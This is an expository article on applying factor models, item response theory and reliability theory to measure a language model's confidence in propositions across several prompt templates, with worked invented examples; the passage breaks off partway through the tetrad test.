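# Item response and factor models of language model confidence across prompts

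## What does it mean to treat prompts as measurements of a model's confidence?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Researchers who evaluate these models often also want to measure how confident a model is that a claim is true. They can do this in several ways, which tend to give different results.

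Item response models and factor models handle disagreement between prompts by treating each prompt as an imperfect instrument and estimating what the answers have in common. Both come from psychometrics, which uses answers to test questions to measure things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or shyness. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) review the growing literature that applies these tools to language models in *Large language model psychometrics*. They use "construct" to mean a systematic pattern in a model's responses, without claiming that a psychological state lies behind it. One can read the unobserved quantity in a factor model the same way, at least to begin with.

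### One proposition, four templates

Take the proposition that Lake Baikal is deeper than Lake Tanganyika. A prompt template is a fixed wording and answer format into which one can insert this proposition or any other. Four templates will do for illustration:

- **T1** puts "True or false?" after the proposition. The measurement is the probability of the token "True".
- **T2** turns the proposition into a direct question. The measurement is the probability of the token "Yes".
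- **T3** asks for the chance that the proposition is true, as a percentage. The measurement is the number the model writes.
- **T4** offers a list of verbal labels such as "Likely". The measurement is a number assigned to the label the model picks.

Published studies use close variants of these. For a true-or-false prompt, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, divide the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False", which excludes probability on other tokens. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) has ten labels, from "No chance" (0 to .1) to "Almost certain" (.9 to 1), and the midpoint of each range would serve as the number for T4. In both studies the model rates an answer it gave earlier, which is a slightly different task from rating a free-standing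 proposition.

Suppose T1 gives .92 for the Baikal proposition, T2 gives .81, T3 gives .85, and T4 gives "Very good chance", with a midpoint of .75. These numbers are invented, and real measurements can differ by much more. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured the probability of the tokens in each model's answer, keeping the answer fixed and changing only the text before it. Across five open models and four question sets, the average probability was .149 after the bare question and .732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

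### Credence, and three ways of attributing one

Philosophers call a degree of belief in a proposition a credence and express it as a number from 0 to 1. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) argues that scientists who attribute credences to language models generally mean it literally. Keeling and Street sort the usual techniques for measuring these credences into three groups, and illustrate them with the proposition that Fincher directed *Fight Club*.

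One technique is to ask the model to report its confidence. If it writes "75%", its credence is supposedly .75. Another is to ask the model many times who directed the film and count the answers. If 95 of 100 answers are "David Fincher", the inferred credence is about .95. The third is to read the output probabilities directly, so that a probability of .75 on "True" counts as a credence of .75. T1 and T2 use output probabilities, and T3 and T4 use reports. None of the four uses answer frequencies, though an analyst could add a template that does.

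Keeling and Street see a problem with each technique. A reported number is one random draw, and another draw might have been different. Frequencies depend on settings the user chooses, such as the temperature, which makes the output distribution sharper or flatter. They think users can avoid this problem by keeping the temperature used in training (typically 1) and sampling from the full distribution, but they still see no reason to expect the frequencies to track a credence at all. Matta and colleagues argue similarly, in formal terms, that the frequency of an answer reflects randomness in generating text while the credence reflects uncertainty about the world, and that the two coincide only by assumption.

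Output probabilities have a different problem, which is that they attach to tokens and not to propositions. Keeling and Street try out a series of "bridge principles" to connect the two:

1. The credence is the probability of "Yes". But "yes", "sure" and "absolutely" affirm the proposition just as well.
2. The credence is the summed probability of all the affirmative tokens. But some probability always goes to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle", so the affirmative and negative sums don't add up to 1.
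3. The credence is the affirmative sum divided by the affirmative and negative sums together. But this throws away "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the proposition, and there is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably".

Even a better principle would still face the problem of wording. A model can give different probabilities for "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", so equating its credence with its output for just one of them would be arbitrary.

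The measurement approach avoids some of this because it assumes less. Each template only has to give an answer that tends to rise and fall with the quantity of interest, with some error, so no wording has to be singled out as the one that gives the credence itself. Keeling and Street mention in a footnote that pooling over equivalent wordings might help, but add that one would need independent grounds for thinking that the credence shows up in the pooled result. The measurement approach still needs those grounds. A factor model predicts how the answers should correlate, and those predictions can fail, but their success does not by itself show that the common factor is a credence.

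### The matrix and the model

We can run all four templates on several hundred propositions using one language model with fixed weights and sampling settings. The data form a matrix with a row for each proposition and a column for each template.

It helps to convert the probabilities to log-odds first. The log-odds of a probability $p$ is $\ln\left(p/(1-p)\right)$, which is 0 at $p = .5$ and has no upper or lower limit. For the Baikal row:

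| | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | .92 | .81 | .85 | .75 |
| Log-odds | 2.44 | 1.45 | 1.73 | 1.10 |

On the log-odds scale, a straight-line model can't predict a probability above 1. The distances between probabilities also change. Going from .50 to .60 adds 0.41, whereas going from .98 to .99 adds 0.70, because the odds roughly double, from 49 to 1 to 99 to 1.

The conversion fails at the extremes because 0 and 1 have no finite log-odds. If the model writes "100%" under T3, the analyst has to substitute a value such as .995 (log-odds 5.29) or .999 (log-odds 6.91), and the gap between those log-odds is larger than the spread of the Baikal row. In the model that Matta and colleagues studied most closely, both stated confidence and true-or-false probabilities clustered near the ends of the scale, so this problem is not rare. T4 has the opposite limitation. Its ten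 labels are converted to midpoints, so its log-odds always stay between −2.94 and 2.94.

Each cell of the matrix is an *indicator*, an observed response that serves as an imperfect measure of something unobserved. The unobserved thing is the *latent variable*, or *factor*, and it has one value per proposition. Each template has an *intercept*, its constant tendency to give high or low answers at a given level of the factor, and a *loading*, the amount by which its answers change when the factor rises by one unit. Whatever the factor and the intercept leave unexplained in a cell is the *residual*. For proposition $i$ and template $j$:

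$$x_{ij} = \text{intercept}_j + \text{loading}_j \times \text{factor}_i + \text{residual}_{ij}$$

The factor has no natural unit, so analysts usually give it a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the propositions. A value of 1 then means one standard deviation above the average proposition in this set, rather than a probability of 1.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that T1 has an intercept of 0.5 and a loading of 1.8, T4 has an intercept of 0.3 and a loading of 0.6, and the Baikal proposition has a factor value of 1. The model predicts log-odds of 0.5 + 1.8 = 2.3 for T1. The actual log-odds is 2.44, so the residual is 0.14. For T4, the prediction is 0.9 and the residual is 0.20. A proposition with a factor value of −1 has a predicted probability of .21 under T1 and .43 under T4, compared with .91 and .71 for the Baikal proposition. The same difference in factor value changes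 the prediction more under T1 because T1 has a larger loading, which is the change in predicted log-odds per unit of the factor.

Intercepts don't affect correlations. If a template added the same nonzero amount to every log-odds, its results would correlate perfectly with the original's but differ for every proposition. So a high correlation between two templates' log-odds isn't evidence that either gives the right level of confidence.

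Changing the temperature causes few problems for a template like T1. If one uses only the probabilities of "True" and "False", raising the temperature from 1 to 2 halves the log-odds of every proposition, because the model's raw token scores are divided by the temperature before they are converted into probabilities. This also halves T1's intercept, loading and residuals, but leaves its correlations with the other templates unchanged. The effect on sampled answers, as under T3, is more complicated because the temperature also changes the amount of noise in each draw.

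Changing a prompt's wording can also change how propositions rank. An intercept shifts all answers equally and a positive loading only rescales them, so neither can change the ranking, but residuals can. In the Kim and Kang experiment, the change of context raised the chance that a right answer had a higher token probability than a wrong one from .568 to .757. Those scores are probabilities of whole answers, not of "True", but they show that correcting for level and scale would not have been enough to remove the effect of context.

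The basic model also assumes that residuals under different templates are unrelated, so the columns correlate only because of the factor. Psychometricians call this assumption local independence, and tests of whether a single factor is enough depend mostly on it.

Research on people has also used a straight line in log-odds. *The confidence-noise confidence-boost (CNCB) model of confidence rating data* uses a formula from Zhang and Maloney in which the log-odds of a person's subjective probability equals a slope times the log-odds of the true probability, plus a constant. With a slope of 0.6 and a constant of zero, which leaves .5 unchanged, a true probability of .90 becomes a subjective .79. The slope corresponds to the loading in a factor model, and the constant to the intercept. However, the formula starts from an objective probability, whereas the factor has to be estimated from the answers.

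For yes-or-no answers, item response theory uses the same kind of line to model the probability of a "yes", and calls the loading *discrimination*. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) fits a model of this type separately for each language model, using 16 outputs on each of 500 cases per domain.

### Why ability tests answer a different question

Most uses of item response theory in AI evaluation start from another matrix, in which the language models are the test-takers. A current example is Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, with 192 models and eight safety benchmarks containing 5,255 test questions. Each row is a model, each column is a question, and each cell records whether the benchmark counts the response as a success. The probability of success is

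$$P(x_{mj} = 1) = \sigma\left(a_j(\theta_m - b_j)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ turns log-odds back into a probability, $\theta_m$ is the ability of model $m$, $b_j$ is the difficulty of question $j$ and $a_j$ its discrimination. Multiplying out the bracket gives a loading of $a_j$ and an intercept of $-a_j b_j$, so the mathematics is the same straight line as before. What differs is the rows.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated one ability per benchmark for each model, then factor-analysed those abilities across the 134 models with complete scores. Three factors (refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm) explained 77% of the variance, while a single factor explained only 47%. These factors describe how models differ from one another, which doesn't imply that any one model's confidence has three dimensions. A single model provides only one row of abilities, and correlations can't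 be calculated from one row.

Suppose three models have average log-odds of 0, 1 and 2 under T1, and the same averages under T3, only because training made some sound surer than others. The averages correlate perfectly across models, but T1 and T3 could still be unrelated from one proposition to the next within each model. Two templates can also correlate closely within every model while the models' averages are unrelated.

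Psychologists know this as the problem of ergodicity. *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* explains it with height and weight, which are correlated both across people and within one child as they grow. If the two correlations are identical, height and weight are ergodic, and findings about people in general apply to the single child. Often such findings don't apply to individuals. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes work by Fisher and colleagues on six samples, in which fear and avoidance correlated only positively between individuals, but within individuals the correlation was sometimes absent and in a few cases negative. The number and make-up of factors can change too. *Applying P-Technique Factor Analysis to Explore Person-Specific Models of Readiness-to-Exercise* compares factor analyses of single people over time with the usual analysis across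 people, and finds that the structures differ. These studies show that the discrepancy occurs in practice, but they follow a person through time, while the rows here are propositions, so they don't show how large it would be for language models.

Difficulty has the same problem as correlation. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025) point out in *Beyond the Singular* that a question's difficulty estimated from a pool of models can mislead about one target model, because a question that is easy for one model may be hard for another. They therefore fix the model and sample 50 answers to each question. This is closer to the propositions-by-templates design, but their latent quantity is the probability of a correct answer, and they use the same prompt for every repetition.

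Fixing the model and varying the propositions has a practical advantage, because a study can include thousands of propositions but relatively few models. Estimates from small groups of models are unstable. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half, the 25 most discriminating questions of one safety benchmark kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the other half. Adding statistical constraints raised the figure to 68%. But researchers have to choose the propositions, and their choice affects the results. In a set of obvious truths, the factor would hardly vary, so the correlations between templates would drop even if the templates worked exactly as before.

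### A running example

The following correlations between the four templates are invented to make the arithmetic of factor models easy to follow. They represent correlations between log-odds across many propositions, with one model fixed.

| | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 ("True") | 1 | .72 | .63 | .54 |
| T2 ("Yes") | .72 | 1 | .56 | .48 |
| T3 (percentage) | .63 | .56 | 1 | .42 |
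| T4 (verbal label) | .54 | .48 | .42 | 1 |

All the correlations are positive, as expected if the templates measure something in common. T1 has the highest correlation with each of the other templates and T4 the lowest. The weakest correlation is between T3 and T4, the two templates under which the model outputs its confidence in words or numbers, so there is no sign here that a shared format inflates the agreement. An analyst might average the four columns. The quality of that average depends on its reliability, which is the share of its variance that is not measurement error.

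The correlations may be much weaker in real data. Four of the six link a token probability to a stated confidence, and *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that across 30 models and 10 tasks, confidence expressed in language and confidence read from internal signals agreed only weakly from one instance to the next. The .63 between T1 and T3 is therefore probably higher than real data would show.

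## How reliable is an average over prompts?

Averaging the answers from several templates should bring out what they share and cancel some of what is peculiar to each. Classical test theory describes how well this works. Its basic equation splits every observed score into a true score and an error:

$$X = T + E$$

Here $X$ is the log-odds that one template gives for one proposition. Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick gave the theory its standard form in 1968, and most of its implications for prompts depend on how they defined $T$.

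### True scores

The true score is the expected value of the observed score over hypothetical repetitions of the measurement, so it exists by definition once someone has settled what counts as a repetition. The error is the observed score minus the true score, so it averages to zero over the repetitions. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, contrast this definition with a "platonic" view, in which the true score is the real amount of whatever the tester wants to measure.

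A true score over templates is therefore not enough to establish a credence. If we asked a model in ten different ways how pleasant the sentence about Lake Baikal sounds, the sentence would have a true score over those prompts too, so Keeling and Street's demand for independent grounds also applies to true scores.

The true score also depends on which templates are admissible. Lee and Harris write that no definition of a repetition is universally correct, and the investigator has to choose one. The four log-odds for the Baikal proposition average 1.68, a probability of .84. Suppose a fifth template asks "Are you certain that Lake Baikal is deeper than Lake Tanganyika?" and gives log-odds of −0.50. The average drops to 1.24, a probability of .78. Whether .78 is the better estimate depends on whether asking about certainty is an acceptable way of asking about truth, which cannot be determined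 from any statistic computed on the five answers.

The choice of which prompts to include can matter a great deal. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) measured models' accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, using four prompt templates. A fifth template left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses ran on and got cut off. Messing excluded this template, and the prompt-related share of the variance in the estimated score was less than 3%. Including it and marking the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised that share to 70%.

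The template also includes the rule for extracting an answer from the response. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports a case in which the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning but the scoring program checked only the first character of the response. Apparent accuracy on a science test fell by 72–88% in all five of the main models. Two separate fixes recovered about 94% and 103% of the loss, so the models had mostly been giving correct answers that the program failed to recognize.

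It seems fair to exclude a template because it produces unreadable answers. But if the analyst excludes templates because they disagree with the others, the remaining ones will agree partly because they were selected for agreement. It is safer to set the rules for including templates before looking at the correlations.

### Error without randomness

People usually think of measurement error as noise that changes from one occasion to the next. T1 and T2 have almost none of it. They involve no sampling, so running the same template again should give the same numbers. (This is worth checking. Messing cites work in which differences in computing infrastructure shifted results by up to nine percentage points even at a temperature of zero.)

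If a repetition means running the same template again, T1 and T2 have no error, and each one's true score is its observed score. Both are perfectly reliable in this sense, even though they give .92 and .81 for the same proposition.

Error arises when a repetition means using a different template. T1 gives the Baikal proposition log-odds of 2.44, which is 0.76 above the four-template average. Suppose that T1 is 0.40 above the average across all the propositions in the study. That 0.40 is a property of the template. The other 0.36 is an *interaction* between the template and the proposition, the amount by which T1 is higher for Baikal than its general level would predict. Perhaps "True or false?" raises the log-odds of sentences that sound like quiz answers. Running T1 again would not change the 0.36. It counts as error only because the analyst wants a conclusion that doesn't depend on T1.

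Averaging reduces interactions to the extent that they are unrelated across templates. If T2 favours the same quiz-like sentences as T1, averaging the two won't help much.

T3 has both kinds of error when the model samples its percentage. *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) separates them by computing one agreement score across repeated runs of the same prompt and another across reworded prompts. A high score on the first is only weak evidence of a high score on the second.

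### How similar the templates have to be

Formulas for the reliability of an average assume that the templates are similar to some degree. Psychometricians distinguish several degrees of similarity, which are easiest to define with the parameters of the factor model. One can treat the part of an answer that comes from the intercept, the loading and the factor as the template's true score, and the residual as its error.

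| Templates are | Loadings | Intercepts | Residual variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | equal | equal | equal |
| Tau-equivalent | equal | equal | can differ |
| Essentially tau-equivalent | equal | can differ | can differ |
| Congeneric | can differ | can differ | can differ |

Parallel templates are interchangeable. With tau-equivalent templates, every proposition has the same true score under each template, but some templates can be noisier than others. (Tau is the Greek letter psychometricians use for the true score.) With essentially tau-equivalent templates, the true scores can also differ by a constant. Congeneric templates only have to measure the same factor, so a proposition's true score under one is a linear function of its true score under another.

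Different prompts are unlikely to be parallel. The invented loadings of T1 and T4 were unequal, which rules out even tau-equivalence. Loadings in real data are probably unequal too, because T4's verbal labels restrict its log-odds to a narrower range. The congeneric model is therefore a more realistic starting point, although the best-known reliability coefficient requires stronger assumptions.

### Cronbach's alpha and the Spearman-Brown formula

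That coefficient is Cronbach's alpha. For $k$ columns it is

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\text{sum of the column variances}}{\text{variance of the row totals}}\right)$$

It works because unrelated errors add to the variance of each column but don't make the columns vary together. The more the columns vary together, the larger the variance of the totals is relative to the sum of the columns' variances.

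We can calculate alpha for the running example from the correlation matrix. This treats every column as standardised, with a variance of 1, so that no template dominates just because its log-odds are more spread out. The four variances add up to 4. The six correlations add up to 3.35 and average .558. Each of them appears twice in the matrix, so the row totals have a variance of 4 + 6.70 = 10.70, and

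$$\alpha = \frac{4}{3}\left(1 - \frac{4}{10.70}\right) = .835$$

About 83% of the variance in the averages is therefore true-score variance, if alpha's assumptions hold, and about 17% is error.

If we assume for simplicity that every column has a standard deviation of 1.5 log-odds, the standard error of measurement for an average of four templates is 0.50. This is the standard deviation of the differences between observed and true scores. For the Baikal average of 1.68, the range within one standard error runs from a probability of .77 to one of .90, so even a reliability of .835 leaves a fair amount of doubt about any single proposition. Lee and Harris add that the standard error usually varies with the level of the score, so the same figure may not fit both a proposition near .5 and one near .99.

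Alpha can be too low or too high. It is too low if the loadings are unequal and the residuals unrelated. This applies to the example, because the correlations range from .42 to .72, whereas tau-equivalent standardised columns would all correlate equally. A related coefficient, omega, allows for unequal loadings. Alpha can be too high if residuals are related, because it counts anything the columns share as true score.

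The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliability would change with a different number of comparable templates. If templates have an average correlation of $\bar r$, an average of $k$ of them has a reliability of

$$\frac{k\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\bar r}$$

With $\bar r$ = .558, this gives:

| Number of templates | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted reliability | .558 | .717 | .835 | .910 | .953 |

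Increasing the number of templates from four to eight raises reliability by .075, and increasing it to sixteen adds another .043. If the average correlation were only .20, four templates would have a reliability of .50, and it would take 36 templates to reach .90. This lower correlation may be relevant because there is evidence that stated confidence and internal signals agree only weakly.

The four extra templates are comparable only if they correlate with the old ones, and with each other, about as well as the old ones do among themselves. If the analyst instead added four trivial rewordings of T1, these would correlate very highly with T1 and with each other. Alpha would go up, but mostly because five of the eight columns would share whatever is peculiar to T1. The average would be a more consistent measure of how the model responds to "True or false?", but it might be a worse measure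 of anything more general.

Alpha also doesn't measure the effect of anything that stays the same in all the columns. If all four templates follow the same system prompt, its effect can't show up as disagreement between them. Kim and Kang's results show how much the preceding text can matter, so a condition that analysts held fixed could have a larger effect than all the conditions they varied.

### Biases that averaging doesn't remove

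Suppose that every template adds the same bias $b$ to the log-odds, on top of its own error. The average over $k$ templates is

$$\bar X_i = T_i + b + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} E_{ij}$$

where $T_i$ now stands for the unbiased value. As $k$ grows the last term shrinks toward zero, but $b$ stays the same. With a bias of 0.7, a proposition that should get .50 ends up at about .67, whether the analyst uses four templates or four thousand. Reliability doesn't register the problem, because it is a ratio of variances and a constant has no variance. A textbook chapter, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. It is perfectly reliable and always wrong.

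A shared bias can also vary from one proposition to the next. If all four templates give higher probabilities to claims that sound familiar, whether or not the model would otherwise treat them as likely, the columns become more similar and alpha goes up. Lee and Harris make the same point about biased estimates of ability. They note that if a reliability coefficient includes the variance of the bias, that variance is grouped with the true score and raises reliability.

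An analyst can correct for the bias by varying whatever might be causing it. If the model tends to assign too much probability to affirmative tokens, the analyst can add templates in which the affirmative answer means the proposition is *false*, and reverse the sign of their log-odds. The bias would then raise the log-odds from the original templates and lower the reversed log-odds from the new ones, so an average that weights both kinds equally would cancel it. Adding more templates with "True" as the affirmative answer would only estimate the biased value more precisely.

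### Splitting the error into its sources

Classical test theory has a single error term. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed, divides that term according to where the variation comes from. It calls each source of variation, such as templates or runs, a *facet*, and treats the templates in a study as a sample from a larger universe of admissible ones. For proposition $i$, template $j$ and run $r$:

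$$x_{ijr} = \mu + p_i + t_j + (pt)_{ij} + e_{ijr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $p_i$ is how far the proposition lies above or below it, $t_j$ is the general level of the template, $(pt)_{ij}$ is the interaction and $e_{ijr}$ is variation between runs. Each term except $\mu$ has a variance, written $\sigma^2_p$, $\sigma^2_t$, $\sigma^2_{pt}$ and $\sigma^2_e$. With only one run per cell, an analyst can't separate the interaction from run-to-run noise. This hardly matters for T1 and T2, which have almost no noise, but sampled answers require repeated runs.

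There are two reliability coefficients, depending on what the scores are for. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), which treats three families of prompts as a sample from the strategies people commonly use, calls them relative and absolute. Relative reliability concerns differences between propositions. With $n_t$ templates and $n_r$ runs of each, it is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p + \sigma^2_{pt}/n_t + \sigma^2_e/(n_t n_r)}$$

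Absolute reliability adds $\sigma^2_t/n_t$ to the denominator, because a template that raises every answer changes the level of the scores without changing their order.

With one run per template, relative reliability equals alpha. In the running example, $\sigma^2_p$ is .558 and the interaction and noise together are .442, so relative reliability for four templates is .835, as before. The correlation matrix contains no information about $\sigma^2_t$. If $\sigma^2_t$ were .20, absolute reliability would be .777 for four templates and .874 for eight.

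Attributing a credence to a model requires absolute reliability. To tell whether the model gives a proposition .8 or .6, we have to account for the fact that some templates produce higher values than others. Alpha ignores those differences, so reporting it alone doesn't establish absolute reliability. Absolute reliability is also harder to estimate, because four templates give only four values for estimating how much templates differ in general.

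The components can also be used to compare designs before running them, which is called a decision study. When most of the disagreement is between templates, repeated runs add little reliability for the number of answers they require. Suppose the .442 consists of .342 for the interaction and .10 for noise between runs. Running each of the four templates ten times would raise relative reliability from .835 to .864 and require 40 answers per proposition. Running eight templates once each would raise it to .910 with only eight answers.

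*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) applies the same theory to the measured preferences of language models. It compares the variation that belongs to a model across instruments with the variation specific to a particular pairing of model and instrument. If nearly all the variation is specific to the pairing, the measurement describes the pairing rather than the model. Similarly, a confidence measurement could be said to describe the pairing of a proposition with a template, rather than the proposition, if the interaction between propositions and templates were much larger than the variance among propositions.

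If T4 has a smaller loading than T1, its answers are too low for likely propositions and too high for unlikely ones, compared with the average template. Generalizability theory includes this regular pattern in $\sigma^2_{pt}$, along with everything else specific to a template and a proposition. A factor model estimates the loading separately and leaves only the irregular part in the residual.

### Evidence from labels and accuracy

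Several studies from 2026 estimate how much prompts matter, mostly for labels or the accuracy of answers. Their figures show that the problem is serious, but one can't use them directly as components of credence in the formulas above.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the propositions-by-templates design, since it decomposes the variance for one model at a time. The rows are test questions, and the columns are versions of the prompt altered with typos, extra spaces, added quotation marks, personas or paraphrases. Each cell records whether the model answered correctly. The variance is divided into a part between questions and a part within questions. The within-question part made up roughly half of the total for most open-weight models, and more than a quarter for the two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

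A prompt share of one half would correspond to an absolute reliability of about .50 for a single wording. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so their prompt share includes any run-to-run noise and is an upper limit. Scoring answers as right or wrong also affects this share. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in nine of ten versions and another in five of ten. The variances within the questions are .09 and .25, which average .17, while the variance between the two success rates is only .04. Prompts would account for 81% of the variance, even if the model's log-odds for the second answer had varied only slightly around the point where it switches to another option.

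The size of the prompt component again depends on which prompts are admissible. For Llama 3.1 8B, without worked examples in the prompt, the most harmful kind of padding reduced average accuracy by 21.6 percentage points, whereas none of the three kinds of paraphrase reduced it. All of these changes preserve the meaning in the sense that the correct answer stays the same, but a universe of paraphrases would give a much smaller prompt component than a universe that included stray quotation marks.

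Wording alone can have large effects in other tasks. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, tested GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B on two labelling tasks at a temperature of zero. Each task had 20 prompts with the same meaning, half formal and half conversational. In one task, the models sorted 500 questions by the type of answer they call for, such as a person or a number. Accuracy ranged across prompts from .546 to .808 for GPT-4o mini and from .392 to .756 for Llama. A single researcher wrote all the prompts, so the differences between research groups could be larger.

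Liu measures "inter-prompt reliability" by how often two prompts produce the same label. This is an agreement rate, not a reliability coefficient in the classical sense, because it doesn't compare error with the variance among the things measured. If nearly all the items deserved the same label, two prompts could agree almost always and still fail to distinguish the exceptions.

The other task is nearer to credence. The models graded 1,200 political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact on a six-step scale of truthfulness. When Liu gave partial credit for nearby grades, agreement was high and varied by only about 3% between pairs of prompts. Liu concludes that factual knowledge anchors the answers, and describes the models as stubbornly consistent even when wrong. The models look less consistent under exact matching, where agreement ranged from .46 to .71, so two prompts with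 the same meaning led to different grades for between 29% and 54% of the statements. The small variation under partial credit means that the *rate* of agreement was similar across pairs of prompts, which is compatible with a lot of disagreement about individual statements. Also, "half true" is a judgment about a statement's content and doesn't mean that the model gives it a credence of .5.

Liu also tested majority voting, which combines labels across prompts much as averaging combines log-odds. On the question-sorting task, mean agreement for GPT-4o mini rose from .71 with single prompts to about .95 with groups of ten. Some of this gain may come from overlap, because two random groups of ten drawn from the same twenty prompts have five in common on average. Liu warns that voting can entrench an error that the prompts share, which is the same problem as shared bias.

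In the safety part of Messing's study, three language models acting as judges rated 141 responses as safe or unsafe. Each judge rated every response eight times for each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures, giving 50,760 ratings in total. Disagreement between judges about particular responses accounted for 43.9% of the variance, and prompt wording for about 4%.

Wording could still have a substantial effect on a model's confidence. Messing's figures concern the overall proportion of safe responses, and 94% of the ratings were "safe", so most responses left little room for wording to matter. The figures also depend heavily on the scale, since refitting the model in log-odds raised the share for disagreement between judges from 44% to 87%. The design for measuring credence holds one language model fixed, which removes differences between judges, so prompts would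 account for a larger share of the remaining variation.

Messing also shows that collecting more data does not remove the error from using a single prompt. The data included 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Three language models judged these matches, using five prompt wordings. In simulations, ordinary 95% confidence intervals based on one judge, one wording and 2,000 matches contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time. Adding matches made the intervals narrower, but they stayed centred on the result for that one combination. The same problem arises when an analyst asks about thousands of propositions with a single template.

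*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* measures token probabilities and stated confidence for ten instruction-tuned models, on five benchmarks with five prompt variants each. Its main outcome for confidence is calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches the proportion of answers it gets right. But calibration summarizes a whole set of questions. Two variants could be equally well calibrated while giving high confidence to different questions, and only correlating their confidence across questions would show this.

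## How can one test whether a single latent factor is enough?

Averaging over templates makes sense if they all measure one thing in common. A one-factor model makes the same assumption, but it also restricts how the templates can correlate with each other, so data can contradict it.

### The correlations that one factor implies

Suppose we standardise each column of log-odds, so that every template has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the propositions. For proposition $i$ and template $j$, the model is then

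$$z_{ij} = \lambda_j f_i + e_{ij}$$

where $f_i$ is the factor, with a variance of 1, $\lambda_j$ is the standardised loading and $e_{ij}$ is the residual. To get the correlation between templates $j$ and $k$, we multiply their two equations and average over propositions. This produces four terms. Three of them are zero, because the model assumes that residuals are unrelated to the factor and to each other, and the remaining one gives

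$$r_{jk} = \lambda_j \lambda_k$$

So each correlation is the product of two loadings. Each template's variance is $\lambda_j^2 + \psi_j = 1$, where $\psi_j$ is the variance of its residual.

In the running example, T1 correlates .72 with T2 and .63 with T3, and T2 correlates .56 with T3. If we multiply the first two correlations and divide by the third, the loadings of T2 and T3 cancel:

$$\lambda_1^2 = \frac{r_{12}\, r_{13}}{r_{23}} = \frac{.72 \times .63}{.56} = .81$$

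The loading of T1 is therefore .9. Dividing T1's three correlations by .9 gives loadings of .8 for T2, .7 for T3 and .6 for T4.

This calculation used only four of the six correlations. If one factor is enough, the other two should be .8 × .6 = .48 for T2 and T4, and .7 × .6 = .42 for T3 and T4. Both match the table exactly because the correlations were invented using these loadings. Real correlations would match only approximately even if the model were true, because any finite set of propositions adds sampling error.

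### Units, and the number of templates a test needs

The data can't determine the factor's unit, zero point or direction. Doubling every factor value and halving every loading leaves the predictions unchanged. So does adding a constant to every factor value and adjusting the intercepts to compensate, or reversing the sign of the factor and of all the loadings. Analysts have to set all three by convention, usually with the mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1 used so far and a direction in which higher values go with affirming the proposition.

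Another convention is to give one template an intercept of 0 and a loading of 1, which puts the factor on that template's log-odds scale. If we use T1, the Baikal proposition's earlier factor value of 1 becomes 2.3, or a probability of .91. If we use T4, it becomes 0.9, or a probability of .71. Both versions fit equally well, so a factor can look like a credence only because the analyst put it on one template's scale.

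Even with the units fixed, there may be too few correlations to estimate the loadings. *Structural Analysis of Covariance and Correlation Matrices* (Jöreskog, 1978) gives a counting rule. With $p$ templates there are $p(p+1)/2$ variances and covariances, and if a model has more free parameters than that, they can't all be estimated. The one-factor model has $2p$ free parameters, a loading and a residual variance for each template. The number of variances and covariances minus the number of free parameters is the *degrees of freedom*, the number of independent restrictions that the data could violate.

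| Templates | Variances and covariances | Parameters | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 10 | 55 | 20 | 35 |

With two templates, many pairs of loadings fit their correlation equally well. In slides from the Personality Project, two simulated tests correlate .45, which could come from loadings of .9 and .5 or of .75 and .6.

With three templates, we can solve for the loadings exactly, so no information is left to test the model. Three positive correlations always have a solution, but it can include a negative variance, which is impossible. If T1 correlated .8 with both T2 and T3, and T2 and T3 correlated .5 with each other, the squared loading of T1 would be 1.28 and its residual variance −.28. Such a result is a reason to doubt the single-factor model, but most sets of three correlations give plausible loadings whether or not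 a single factor produced them.

Three templates are enough to test stricter models, because these have fewer parameters. Jöreskog, for example, assumed that tests differ only in length and fitted this model to three sections of the Scholastic Aptitude Test taken by 900 candidates. The model has four parameters, which leaves two degrees of freedom, and it was not rejected (p = .09). Assuming equal loadings for three templates would also leave two degrees of freedom, but if that model failed, the reason could be unequal loadings rather than more than one factor.

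### The tetrad test

With four templates, there are three ways to divide them into two pairs. For each division we can multiply the correlation within one pair by the correlation within the other:

$$r_{12}r_{34} = .72 \times .42 = .3024$$
$$r_{13}r_{24} = .63 \times .48 = .3024$$
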